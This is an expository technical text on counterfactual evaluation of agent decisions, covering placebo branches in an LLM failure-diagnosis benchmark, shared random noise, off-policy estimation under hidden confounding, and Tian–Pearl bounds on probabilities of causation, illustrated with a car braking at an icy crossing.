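Each row uses the factual branch as the baseline. In the first row, comparing with the original crash instead would credit braking with 90 percentage points rather than 20. The factual branch serves the same purpose as the placebo group in a drug trial, which shows how many patients would have recovered without the drug.

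Learned agents often do better on a second try. When Lim and colleagues returned the language model Gemini Flash 3.0 to the moment just after its own mistakes, it completed the task in 9 of 17 cases without any correction.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) includes the placebo in a test of how well language models diagnose failures. The failures come from smaller language models that handle refunds, cancellations and stock for a simulated online shop. The shop is deterministic, so runs differ only because the agent makes different choices.

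1. A second model, the diagnoser, receives the full record of a failed run and learns that it failed, but not why. It names one step and one replacement action.
2. The evaluators restore the shop to the moment before that step by repeating every earlier action. They change nothing until they have confirmed that every response from the shop matches the record byte for byte.
3. They carry out the replacement action and let the original agent continue by itself, five times.
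4. They also run five continuations in which the agent's original action is repeated at the same step. This is the placebo.

The score, which Canale and Soulis call causal repair, is a difference of two success rates:

causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

The diagnoser can't pass advice to the agent, because the evaluators delete or shorten any free text in the replacement action.

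Canale and Soulis started with 124 failed first attempts and kept the 78 that were systematic, meaning that the agent failed at least two of three attempts at the task. They then repeated the agent's own action at its first irreversible step, such as a refund, and kept a failure only if at most one of five continuations succeeded. That left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps.

The 13 diagnosers scored between +32.3 and +51.3 points. The best was xAI's Grok 4.7, with a 95% interval from +40 to +63. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and there were five failures that no model diagnosed correctly. The ranking also depends on how much reasoning each model could do. Claude Haiku 5.5 came last, but its score rose to +47.4 when the researchers let it reason for longer.

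The placebo made a large difference at some steps and almost none at others. Grok 4.7's replacements led to success in 55.8% of continuations, so the original actions at the steps it chose must have done so in about 4.5%. At steps picked at random, the original action led to success in 27.7%, even in this set of persistent failures. Without a placebo, an evaluator would have reported a repair of almost 28 points at those steps even though no action had been replaced. The placebo has to start from the same step as the replacement because an earlier step generally gives the agent more chances to choose differently. At the final step, the placebo's success rate is always zero because repeating the original action recreates the failed ending.

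In one run of 44 steps, the agent's e-mail to a customer about compensation failed the final check. Seven diagnosers replaced the e-mail at step 43. Each scored +80, because all five of its continuations succeeded, compared with one of five with the original e-mail. Another diagnoser changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and none of its continuations succeeded. Three of five succeeded in the placebo branch, which kept the original refund, so this diagnoser scored −60. Without the placebo, the change would have looked useless rather than harmful. Five runs per branch are too few to be sure about any single case, so the scores are more reliable as averages over all 62 failures.

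Canale and Soulis also tested the shortcut of always choosing the last step. Earlier benchmarks compare a diagnosis with a label marking where the run went wrong, and on several of them a program that always names the last step is correct 67–96% of the time. When they forced OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to intervene at the last step, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1, a loss of 17.1 points (95% interval: 6 to 28). One action at the end presumably can't reverse a refund that the agent has already paid. When the diagnosers chose the last step themselves, their replacements succeeded 90% of the time, but most of those runs lacked only a single closing action.

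A high score shows that a change works, but it doesn't show where the failure began. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, a diagnoser can repair the run at either step. The scores may not carry over to other settings, because all 62 failures come from one simulated shop and 41 of them come from a single agent. The procedure, however, needs only an environment that the evaluator can restore and an automatic test of the outcome.

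### Fresh noise and shared noise

At the crossing, chance also enters through the road, the wind and the other traffic. The evaluator can draw this noise separately for each branch, or give the braking branch the same noise as the factual branch. Statisticians call the second method common random numbers. On average both methods give the same difference between the crash rates, but their random errors differ. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the formula:

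variance of the estimated difference = (variance at speed + variance under braking − 2 × covariance) / number of runs per action

Each run either ends in a crash or does not, so the variance of one run is p(1 − p), where p is the crash rate. This gives 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 at speed and 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 under braking. The covariance measures how much crashes under the two actions tend to occur together, and it is zero with separate draws. With 100 runs per action, the standard error of the 0.20 difference is √((0.21 + 0.09) / 100), or about 0.055.

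If the branches share their noise, and any noise that causes a crash under braking also causes one at speed, both actions lead to a crash in 10% of the pairs. The covariance is then 0.10 − 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.07, and the standard error falls to √(0.16 / 100) = 0.04. About 53 shared pairs would be as precise as 100 separate runs of each action. If the branches share only the road surface, the standard error is about 0.046.

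Sharing noise between branches can make a comparison less precise. At this crossing, swerving leads to a crash with probability 0.10 on ice and 0.45 on a dry road, whereas keeping speed is riskier on ice. The outcomes of the two actions therefore have negative covariance, and using the same surface in both branches raises the standard error of their difference from 0.067 to 0.073.

*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) subtracts one outcome from the other for each seed and then averages the differences. Treating the paired runs as two separate samples would give the wrong standard error.

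Pairs also show how the choice of action affects a single episode. Buffalo and colleagues give the example of an infection that occurs if a random number between 0 and 1 is below the probability of infection. If a simulator decided crashes this way, a number below 0.10 would mean a crash under both actions, a number from 0.10 to 0.30 would mean a crash that braking prevents, and a higher number would mean no crash under either action. Separate draws for the two actions don't allow this sorting. However, the sorting is only as reliable as the rule the programmer chose for turning random numbers into crashes.

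Programmers usually try to share noise by starting both branches with the same seed. The generator then produces the same sequence of numbers in both, but each chance event uses the next number in the sequence. If the simulator draws a number for tyre slip only when the vehicle brakes, the braking branch uses one more number than the factual branch. The number that set the strength of a gust in one branch then sets the arrival of another car in the other, and every later event shifts as well. Buffalo and colleagues show the same problem with a vaccine that has no effect. The simulation uses random numbers to check whether the vaccine works, and the epidemic then takes a different course. Each branch still has the right probabilities by itself, but the two no longer share their noise.

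Their remedy is to compute each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "gust at second 3". An extra event in one branch then doesn't change the random numbers for the other events. The policy's own random choices also need separate labels. *OSCC* (2026), a study of games with hidden information, uses such labels to keep these choices apart from the environment's chance events. A simple test is to add an action that draws a random number but changes nothing else. If the outcome changes, the branches are not sharing their noise properly, although an unchanged outcome does not prove that they are.

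Some events in one branch have no counterpart in the other. For example, a vehicle that brakes in time drives on and meets traffic that the crashed vehicle never reached. The evaluator has to sample new noise for these events, and needs more of it the longer the branches run.

### How many runs are enough

With 100 separate runs per action, the 95% interval for the effect of braking is the estimate plus or minus about 0.11. That is enough to show that braking helps at this crossing, but most unsafe events are much rarer. Often the evaluator sees no accidents and has to estimate how large the risk could still be.

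If the event has probability p in each run, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 0.05. For small p, the limit is approximately −ln(0.05) / n, or about 3/n. A hundred runs without a crash therefore rule out only crash rates above about 3%, and ruling out rates above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs. The approximation is poor for very small samples, so the evaluator should solve the equation exactly. Five successes in five runs, the best possible result for a replacement in *ReplayRCA*, are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

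The limit applies only to the noise that the evaluator redraws. If all 3,000 runs start from the same dry road, they provide no evidence about icy roads.

Testing many alternative actions requires still more runs. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 actions that make no difference, so each still leads to a crash 30% of the time, and runs each one ten times. The chance that at least one of them shows no crashes is about 44%. An evaluator who picked that action would wrongly report that the accident was avoidable and that this action prevents it. The evaluator should therefore run the best alternative again with fresh noise and use only the new runs to estimate its effect.

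Measuring a small effect can require many runs. Moghaddasi's wildfire study replays each agent's 20 possible actions to the end of the episode under shared noise. Even 256 replays per action were too few to rank a single agent's actions, because chance can affect how much burns far more than one decision by one of eight agents can.

Shorter branches are less noisy. Moghaddasi also replays a single step with and without an agent's water or firebreak, using the same random draw for the fire's spread, so the difference between the two replays comes only from that action. Agents trained on this measure did better than agents trained on a reward shared by the whole team. But a one-step branch leaves out later consequences, and for the vehicle it would end well before the crash.

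Critics, the neural networks that many reinforcement learning methods train to predict future reward, take less effort to use than replay but can greatly overstate the effects of individual actions. Moghaddasi tested four critics that accounted for about 90% of the variation in the team's reward. Their estimates of individual actions' effects were 9 to 42 times as large as the effects measured by replay. The true gap is probably larger, because random error in the replays inflates the measured effects. A critic is trained only on the results of actions the agent took, so it can predict rewards accurately and still be wrong about the actions the agent did not take.

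### What to record for each branch

*BLINDSPOT* includes a template for recording a branch. The second column fills it in for the crossing.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Source episode | The approach that ended in the crash |
| Branch point | Three seconds before the crash, with the identifier of the saved state |
| Observed action | Keep speed |
| Replacement action and its settings | Brake with full force until the vehicle stops |
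| Preserved history | All observations and actions up to the branch point |
| Harm in question | A collision with anything |
| Expected effect | Prevents the harm |
| Status | Executed |
| Outcome | No collision |

A branch's status is "executed" if the evaluator ran it from the saved state, "validated" if fixed rules settle the outcome without a full run, and "estimated" if the evaluator inferred the outcome in some other way. At the crossing, a branch settled by calculating the stopping distance on a road known to be dry could count as validated, while one based on a critic's prediction would be estimated. Asif and colleagues report the three kinds separately and do not treat an estimated branch as equal to an executed one.

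The template has no fields for chance, so an evaluator of accidents should add which noise the branch restored, shared or redrew, how many runs there were, and how many ended in the unsafe event. The record also needs the same counts for the factual branch. Without them, a reader who sees that braking led to 10 crashes in 100 runs can't tell that keeping speed would have led to about 30.

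## Working from logged data when the event cannot be run again

A hospital can't rerun a patient's treatment after a fatal decision, and an investigator can rarely recreate the traffic around a real crash. They have only a log of what happened after the action taken in each episode. To estimate the effect of another action, an evaluator can look for logged episodes in which somebody took it, or fit a model to the log and simulate each action in the model. Both approaches depend on the logging policy, which is the policy or person whose actions the log records.

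### What must hold before a log can answer the question

| Condition | How it can fail at the crossing | Sign in the log |
|---|---|---|
| The logged outcome followed from the logged action | The log contains a brake command, but the brakes did not respond | The speed does not fall after "brake" |
| No hidden factor influenced both the action and the outcome | The drivers saw the ice, but the log leaves it out | Usually none |
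| The logging policy sometimes took the alternative action in such states | Nobody braked on a dry road | Few cases or none |
| The recorded state contains everything from the past that affects what comes next | The ice continues to the next crossing, but the log leaves it out | Earlier events help to predict later ones |

Statisticians call the first three consistency, sequential ignorability and overlap. The first fails when the record of the action is wrong. In *Learning from the Unseen*, Bian, Zhou and Cui (2026) give the example of hospital staff, who may record a drug late, use the wrong code, or give something other than what the physician ordered. Suppose a vehicle brakes on half its approaches, regardless of ice, and 10% of the log entries name the wrong action. The log then shows crashes in 12% of the cases recorded as braking and 28% of the others, instead of 10% and 30%. Bian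 and colleagues use the next state as evidence of the true action, much as a sharp drop in speed shows that a vehicle braked. Their method requires that the entries be more informative than a guess and not themselves affect what happens next.

Whether the second condition holds depends largely on who or what chose the logged actions. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, consider it "almost always violated" when the logging policy is unknown. Physicians, for example, react to how a patient looks, which isn't recorded. By contrast, Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the condition holds if the logged actions came from a policy that used only recorded inputs. A learned policy that can't detect ice can't brake because of it, so ice doesn't violate the condition in that policy's own log. It does if a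 human safety driver takes over on icy days and the log doesn't record the takeovers.

Learned policies are more likely to violate the third condition. Many always choose the same action in a given state, so even a very long log has no data on the alternatives.

The fourth condition can fail even if the logging policy's actions never depended on the missing information. Suppose a vehicle keeps its speed at two crossings on the same road, and the road surface, which was not recorded, is the same at both. A model based only on the recorded state gives a crash probability of 0.30 at each crossing, so the probability of a crash at either is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. The true probability is 0.42, because a vehicle that gets through the first crossing is probably on a dry road, and its crash probability at the second is only 0.17. An evaluator can detect this failure by checking whether including past events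 improves the model's predictions.

### How safer braking can look more dangerous

Suppose human drivers can see the ice and brake on 90% of icy approaches and 10% of dry ones. In 1,000 approaches, they would produce these numbers:

| Surface | Braked | of which crashed | Kept speed | of which crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice | 180 | 72 | 20 | 18 |
| Dry road | 80 | 2 | 720 | 108 |
| Total | 260 | 74 (28%) | 740 | 126 (17%) |

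The drivers who braked had more frequent crashes because 69% of their approaches were on ice, compared with 3% of the other drivers' approaches. If the log leaves out the surface, the evaluator sees only the bottom row, and a longer log only makes the wrong figures more precise. A hidden variable also distorted the evaluation in Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulation.

If the log records the surface, the evaluator can weight the crash rate on each surface by how common that surface is. For braking, this gives a crash rate of 0.2 × 72/180 + 0.8 × 2/80 = 0.10, which is correct.

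The evaluator needs this correction even if the new vehicle has no ice sensor. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) study logs containing a factor that influenced the logged decisions but won't be visible to the deployed policy. Analysts often delete such a factor because the new policy can't use it, but deleting it at the crossing would produce the 28% again. In simulations with 8,000 episodes of five steps, Kim and colleagues made the logged decisions depend increasingly on three such variables. The 95% confidence intervals missed the true value far more than 5% of the time when they discarded the variables, and were much more reliable when they kept them in the analysis.

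Whether the deployed agent would benefit from seeing the variable is a separate question. On simulated Alzheimer's patients, discarding six variables made little difference to the learned policy's value, but letting the policy see one of them, the disease subtype, clearly raised that value.

### Reweighting the logged episodes

Importance sampling estimates the accident rate of a new policy by giving each logged episode a weight:

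weight = product over all steps of π(action | state) / μ(action | state)

estimated accident rate = sum of (weight × outcome) / number of logged episodes

Here π is the new policy, μ is the logging policy, and the outcome is 1 if the unsafe event happened and 0 otherwise. An episode gets more weight if the new policy is more likely than the logging policy to take the logged actions.

To evaluate a policy that always brakes, the evaluator weights each braking case by 1/0.9 on ice and 1/0.1 on a dry road, and gives all other cases zero weight. The 72 crashes on ice then count as 80 and the 2 on dry roads as 20, for a total of 100 crashes in 1,000 approaches, or an estimated crash rate of 0.10. If the log doesn't record the surface, every braking case gets a weight of 1/0.26, and the estimate is 0.28 again.

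A simple check is whether the weights average about 1. If the drivers had never braked on a dry road, the average would be 0.2, which would reveal the gap in the log. But the check can't detect a hidden factor, since the weights that led to the wrong figure of 0.28 also average exactly 1.

Multiplying the ratios over many steps can leave a few episodes with much of the total weight. Suppose the new policy chooses its preferred action out of two with probability 0.9 at every step, while the logging policy chose between them with equal probability. The ratio for each step is then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 if the logged action was the preferred one, and 0.2 otherwise. An episode with the preferred action at all ten steps has a weight of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. Only one episode in 1,024 fits this description, but together these episodes have 35% of the total weight. 10,000 logged episodes therefore provide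 only about as much information as 71 episodes of the new policy. Even with no crashes in 71 episodes, the evaluator could rule out only crash rates above roughly 3/71, or 4%.

This is the "curse of horizon", and *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) shows that it arises even in very simple problems. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that a moderately large log of random actions should contain enough information to evaluate any policy accurately. But importance sampling can't use that information, and works only for policies very close to the logging policy.

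Several changes reduce the variance, but each has a drawback. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes introduces some bias. The evaluator can also estimate μ from the logged histories, even if the true probabilities are known. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (2025) proves that this reduces the variance in large samples, but in small samples adds a bias that grows exponentially with the number of steps. A third option is to avoid the product by comparing how often each policy reaches a given state and takes a given action there. Bian and colleagues use this ratio, which requires the recorded state to be complete.

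### Predicting with a model fitted to the log

For a model-based estimate, the evaluator learns from the log how likely each next state is after each state and action, then runs the new policy in the learned model. This avoids the long products and can fill gaps in the log, but only by making assumptions. Suppose the drivers brake on most icy approaches but never on a dry road, so the log can't be used to check predictions about braking on dry roads. On ice, braking cuts the crash probability from 0.90 to 0.40. A model that applies the same proportional reduction to dry roads predicts a crash probability of 0.067 there instead of the true 0.025, and 0.13 overall instead of the true 0.10.

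Doubly robust estimators combine a model with importance sampling by adding the weighted average of the model's errors on the logged episodes to its prediction. Suppose the true crash probability under braking is 0.10, the model predicts 0.05 on either surface, and all the weights are 10% too large. The model alone gives 0.05 and importance sampling alone gives 0.11. The combination gives 0.05 + 1.1 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 0.105. Its error of 0.005 is the product of the model's error of 0.05 and the 10% error in the weights. Kim and colleagues build their estimator this way.

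None of this removes the bias caused by a hidden factor. Bareinboim and colleagues show that importance sampling and step-by-step model-based evaluation are equivalent in principle. Both give the correct expected reward of 0.676 in a two-stage treatment problem without hidden factors. In another problem, where a hidden factor drives both action and reward, both give 0, but the correct value is 0.4.

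### When nobody recorded the hidden factor

Without a record of the hidden factor, an evaluator can still ask how wrong the estimate could be. Namkoong and colleagues limit the factor's influence with a number Γ (gamma), the largest ratio by which it can change the odds of one action against another. For the drivers at the crossing, the odds of braking are 9 to 1 on ice and 1 to 9 on a dry road, so the true Γ is 81. The limit on the odds of an action also limits how much the people who took it can differ in risk from those who didn't, and so gives a range for each crash probability:

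| Assumed Γ | Brake (truth: 0.10) | Keep speed (truth: 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden factor) | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.15 to 0.20 |
| 81 | 0.08 to 0.79 | 0.13 to 0.37 |

With Γ = 2, both ranges miss the truth. With the correct Γ, both contain it, but they overlap so much that the evaluator can't tell which action is safer. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends trusting an estimate if the range is narrow and collecting more data if it is wide. The range of 0.15 to 0.20 is narrow but wrong, so this advice depends on the assumed limit being right. That limit has to come from people who know how the logged decisions were made.

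The bias can also compound over several decisions. Namkoong and colleagues construct an example in which a hidden coin toss determines the outcome and the actions have no effect. If the logged agent takes a certain action with probability 59% after heads and 41% after tails, Γ is only 2. Yet in episodes where the agent takes that action at all ten steps, good outcomes are 32 times as common as bad ones, so an evaluator would conclude that the action works extremely well.

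They therefore focus on cases where the hidden factor affects a single decision, such as whether to give antibiotics when a patient with sepsis arrives. In a simulation with a true Γ of 5, their bounds showed that giving antibiotics at once was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, while a simpler bound supported that conclusion only up to 1.75.

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assume no limit on the hidden factor. In one example, they recorded a skilled agent playing the video game Pong, then masked the part of the screen that showed its opponent. The agent tended to aim for the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so centre shots looked better in the recordings than they were. Their learner uses the log only for the share of cases in which the recorded agent took the action in question. For the rest, it assumes the lowest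 possible reward and the worst next state. This method worked better than a standard algorithm in tests on twelve Atari games with hidden factors.

A learner that relies on the resulting guarantee can still choose the wrong action. At the crossing, the worst case for braking assumes that it would have led to a crash in all 740 approaches where the drivers kept their speed, which gives a crash probability of 0.81. The worst case for keeping speed is 0.39. A cautious learner would therefore keep its speed, because the worst-case rule favours whatever the logged drivers did most often. Its actual crash probability would be 0.30, which is within the guarantee but three times as high as with braking.

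Some logs contain extra information that helps correct for a hidden factor such as ice. An instrument changes the action but affects the outcome only through that action, like a warning light that comes on at random and makes drivers brake. Comparing approaches with and without the light then helps estimate the effect of braking without distortion from the ice. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) reviews methods based on instruments, as well as one that uses recorded states and actions as stand-ins for the hidden factor.

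### Reusing the noise of a real episode

The methods described so far estimate averages. To learn what would have happened in one episode, the evaluator has to infer that episode's noise from the log and rerun the episode in a model with the same noise. Buesing and colleagues did this in 2018 with counterfactually-guided policy search. They used a version of the puzzle game Sokoban in which the agent has to push three boxes onto three targets on a 10 × 10 grid. At every step, each tile looked empty to the agent with probability 0.9, whatever was on it. They inferred the puzzle's initial layout, which served as the noise. They gave the model the exact rules of movement, so it only had to learn the layouts.

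The log came from an agent that moved at random for 50 steps per episode, and the task was to evaluate three policies that ranged from almost perfect to almost random. When the model generated new layouts, many were malformed or unsolvable, and the estimates were far off. When the model inferred the layouts from the log, the error fell as it used more steps of each episode, and the estimates were accurate with all 50. Importance sampling failed, with a relative error above 0.8 for every policy, because the random agent behaved too differently from all three.

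If the model were perfect, counterfactual and fresh-draw probabilities would agree when averaged over episodes, and inferring the noise would bring no average gain. Inferring the noise helps because it can correct a wrong noise distribution. Suppose a model of the crossing has the right crash probabilities but puts ice on 5% of approaches instead of 20%. Drawing the ice from the model gives a crash probability under braking of 0.044. If every logged vehicle kept its speed and the log shows only whether it crashed, inferring the ice from the crash record raises the estimate to 0.054. If the log also shows how the tyres gripped, so the surface is known, the estimate is the correct 0.10. How much an episode can correct the model therefore depends on how much of the noise can be inferred from what its log records.

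Buesing and colleagues also trained a policy on ten alternative runs of each logged episode. This policy did better than policies trained on invented layouts or on layouts guessed from the first observation alone. But the experiment was unusually favourable. The rules of movement were known exactly, there were no hidden confounders, and the network that inferred the layouts was trained on examples labelled with the true layout. Crash investigators rarely have any of these advantages. Buesing and colleagues warn that if the inferences are wrong, bad luck could be mistaken for bad choices by the agent, which would make the alternative actions look too good.

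### When the change is easier to predict than the outcome

*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to edit the observed outcome. An ordinary world model predicts the next state from the current state and action. The paper's counterfactual world model also receives a transition that occurred, and predicts what would have followed a different action under the same noise.

There are two ways to build a model that predicts what would have happened under a different action. With a simulator, researchers run different actions with the same noise and train a network to predict one result from the other. Without such pairs, they start from an ordinary diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually turning random noise into a picture. They run it backwards from the observed next frame to find the noise that would have produced that frame, and then forwards from that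 noise with the other action.

They tested the second way on the browser game Chrome Dino, in which a dinosaur must jump over or duck under obstacles that appear at random. The counterfactual model kept the obstacles close to their recorded positions, and its pixel error was about a quarter of the ordinary model's. The researchers then trained policies by comparing each recorded outcome with three alternatives from the same state. The table shows the average and spread across 15 training runs.

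| Source of the alternatives | Collisions per 100 obstacles | Survival time |
|---|---|---|
| Real game, fresh noise | 7.3 ± 14.2 | 103.6 ± 29.0 |
| Real game, original noise | 3.3 ± 0.4 | 113.9 ± 7.9 |
| Ordinary world model | 7.9 ± 14.1 | 97.5 ± 28.2 |
| Counterfactual world model | 3.8 ± 1.2 | 109.0 ± 18.9 |

A collision rate can't fall below zero, so a spread of 14 around an average of 8 means that a few training runs went very badly. Keeping the original noise probably helped mainly by preventing these failures. The differences in survival time are small compared with the spread.

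In this game, an ordinary model has to learn which obstacles appear and how often. The counterfactual model can take the obstacle from the recording, so it only has to learn what a jump changes. *Look Back* proves that the error of a model trained on pairs shrinks in proportion to the number of pairs, however complicated the noise is. An ordinary model also has to learn the distribution of the noise, so its worst-case error is larger if the noise can take very many values or changes the next state much more than the action does. A second experiment illustrates this with several agents that share one reward, where the noise for each agent is the behaviour of all the others. An ordinary model has to predict that behaviour, while a counterfactual model can infer its effect from the observed result. The counterfactual model was easier to train.

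The advantage is smaller if the noise changes the effect of the action. At the crossing, swerving is the best response on ice but the worst on a dry road, so a model has to get the surface right to predict the effect of swerving. The advantage also shrinks as the branch gets longer, because more of the noise has no counterpart in the recording.

A model used for training doesn't have to describe the true causal mechanism. *Look Back* includes a proof that exact counterfactuals from any mechanism with the right transition probabilities give correct policy updates on average. This guarantee doesn't extend to evaluating a single crash, because two such mechanisms can imply different answers about whether braking would have prevented it.

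## Why data alone cannot settle what would have happened

Suppose an evaluator has overcome every problem with the log and knows the exact crash probabilities at the crossing, 0.30 for keeping speed and 0.10 for braking. The vehicle kept its speed and crashed. If the evaluator knows nothing about the ice, the probability that braking would also have ended in a crash could be anywhere from 0 to 1/3. Data from millions more approaches would not narrow this range, because each approach shows the outcome of only one action, while the answer depends on how often both actions would lead to a crash on the same approach.

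Statisticians call a quantity that data alone cannot determine "not identifiable." *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) defines a counterfactual as identifiable if any two causal models that give the same distribution of the data also give the same counterfactual.

### The range for two actions

For any fixed value of the noise, the vehicle can respond to the two actions in only four ways: it crashes under both, only at speed, only under braking, or under neither. Pearl, in *Comment*, a reply of June 2000 to the statistician Philip Dawid, sorts all possible values of the noise into these four groups, however complicated the noise is. Let q be the share of approaches on which the vehicle crashes under both actions. The crash rates then fix the other three shares:

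| | Crash under braking | No crash under braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash at speed | q | 0.30 − q | 0.30 |
| No crash at speed | 0.10 − q | 0.60 + q | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 |

No share can be negative, so q lies between 0 and 0.10. Given a crash at speed, the probability of a crash under braking is q / 0.30, which lies between 0 and 1/3.

The next table shows how 1,000 approaches turn out under four values of q. A crash is "repeated" if it happens under both actions, "averted" if it happens only at speed, and "newly caused" if it happens only under braking.

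| How the outcomes go together | Repeated | Averted | Newly caused | Crashes under braking | Probability that braking would also have led to a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal overlap | 100 | 200 | 0 | 100 | 0.33 |
| Same ice, all other noise independent | 75 | 225 | 25 | 100 | 0.25 |
| Fully independent | 30 | 270 | 70 | 100 | 0.10 |
| No overlap | 0 | 300 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Each row could describe a real crossing. Overlap is greatest if any hazard that causes a crash despite braking would also have caused one at speed. There is no overlap if a vehicle at speed hits only cars that cross ahead of it, a braking vehicle is hit only from behind, and the two dangers never occur on the same approach. The second row is the earlier calculation, which inferred the ice from the crash and resampled everything else.

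Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the range for any two crash rates. Their "probability of necessity" is the probability that the event would not have happened without the action, given that both occurred. With p for the crash rate at speed and r for the rate under braking, it satisfies

max(0, p − r) / p ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p, 1 − r) / p

The formula requires that no hidden factor influenced both the action and the outcome, a condition that holds when the policy can't detect ice. At the crossing, it puts the probability that braking would have averted the crash between 2/3 and 1. These bounds are sharp, so narrowing them requires further assumptions.

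A range can still be enough for a verdict. The lower limit exceeds one half whenever the action more than doubles the risk, and Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used this doubling as a test of legal responsibility. Keeping speed triples the risk, so braking would more likely than not have averted the crash, whichever row of the table is true. If the rates were 0.30 and 0.20, the probability could be anything from 1/3 to 1, so a court could not conclude that braking would probably have failed just because the risk had not doubled.

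### Why no average reveals the mechanism

All four rows give 100 crashes under braking because, as Buesing and colleagues showed, counterfactual probabilities averaged over all episodes equal the fresh-draw probability. The proof relies on the fact that the agent's action doesn't change the distribution of the noise. Let u be a value of the noise, o a recorded episode, and c(u) the outcome of braking under noise u, which is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise.

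1. The fresh-draw probability is the sum of P(u) × c(u) over all values of u.
2. P(u) is itself an average over the episodes that could have occurred: the sum of P(o) × P(u | o) over all o.
3. Putting the second line into the first and changing the order of the sums gives the sum over o of P(o) × [the sum over u of P(u | o) × c(u)].

The expression in square brackets is the counterfactual probability of a crash for episode o, so the last line is the average of these probabilities over all episodes.

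The proof works for any mechanism. At the crossing, it gives 0.3a + 0.7b = 0.10, where a is the probability that braking would have led to a crash given that crossing at speed did, and b is the same probability given that crossing at speed was safe. Maximal overlap gives a = 1/3 and b = 0, full independence gives a = b = 0.10, and no overlap gives a = 0 and b = 1/7. An evaluator who tests the brakes on a million approaches will see about 100,000 crashes in all three cases.

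Comparing the average of the counterfactual estimates with the measured crash rate is therefore a good way to find programming errors, but it can't establish that the mechanism is right. Buesing and colleagues show that the average remains correct if the evaluator infers some of the noise and redraws the rest, so the comparison can't be used to determine whether a gust of wind should have stayed the same. The average must also include the safe episodes, because over an archive that contains only crashes it is *a* rather than 0.10.

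Oberst and Sontag point out that different mechanisms can give the same average difference between two policies but change the outcomes of different episodes. In their hospital example, if death rates were 30% under the physicians and 10% under the learned policy, then between 0 and 100 of every 1,000 patients would have lived under the physicians but died under the policy, depending on the mechanism.

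### Data that narrow the range

More detailed records can help. On ice, the crash rates of 0.90 and 0.40 add up to more than 1, so the vehicle must crash under both actions on at least 30% of icy approaches. It can do so on at most 40%, the lower of the two rates. On a dry road, it would crash under both actions on between 0 and 2.5% of approaches. Weighting these ranges by how common each surface is gives between 6% and 10% of all approaches. Dividing by 0.30 gives a probability between 0.20 and 0.33 that braking would have failed. This range includes the earlier 0.25 but rules out full independence and no overlap.

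Human choices can also carry information about the noise, so a hidden factor that distorts a simple comparison of crash rates can help narrow the counterfactual answer. In the earlier log of 1,000 approaches by drivers who could see the ice, 126 drivers who kept their speed crashed, as did 74 who braked. Suppose an experiment has established that braking on every approach leads to 100 crashes. The drivers who braked account for 74 of these, which leaves 26 for those who kept their speed. So at most 26 of the 126 crashes at speed, or 21%, would still have happened if the driver had braked.

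Tian and Pearl construct an example with figures chosen so that this reasoning gives a definite answer. Of 2,000 people, half choose to take a drug and 2 of them die, while 28 of the other half die. A separate trial finds that 14 in 1,000 people die without the drug, so 28 of the 2,000 would die if nobody took it. The 28 non-users who died already account for all of those deaths, so both users who died would have lived without the drug. Real data would rarely fit so neatly. The 2022 paper *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* extends the idea to data sets that record different variables. Combining such data sets can rule out some counterfactual models.

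A learned policy that can't sense the ice offers no such help, because its choices are unrelated to the hidden noise.

### Monotonicity

To get a single number, the evaluator has to assume something about the mechanism. The simplest assumption is monotonicity, meaning that one action is never worse than the other, whatever the noise. At the crossing, this means braking never causes a crash that keeping speed would have avoided. The "newly caused" column is then zero, so the first row applies. Braking would have averted the crash with probability (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.30 = 2/3.

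Epidemiologists use this formula to measure how many cases an exposure caused. Tian and Pearl show that this interpretation is valid only under monotonicity and when there are no hidden common causes. Without monotonicity, the formula gives only the lower bound on the number of cases caused.

Monotonicity fails for braking if another car is following too closely, and it fails badly for swerving. Swerving usually avoids a crash on ice, where 60% of the crashes at speed happen. Given the crash rates on each surface, the probability that swerving would have led to a crash in a case where keeping speed did is at most 0.14 / 0.30 = 0.47. Monotonicity puts this probability at 1, because swerving leads to a crash on 38% of approaches, more often than keeping speed.

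Data can sometimes show that the monotonicity assumption is false. Suppose drivers can see whether the road is icy, and they swerve on ice but keep their speed on dry roads. They crash on 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 14% of approaches, less often than if they always swerved or always kept their speed. If keeping speed were never worse than swerving, no policy could crash less often than always keeping speed. Tian and Pearl derive this test in general form. Passing the test shows only that some monotonic mechanism fits the data, and other mechanisms may fit as well.

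### More than two outcomes

A vehicle's next state is rarely just "crash" or "no crash". Oberst and Sontag show with four possible outcomes how much then depends on the mechanism:

| Outcome | Probability under the original action | Probability under the other action | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 |

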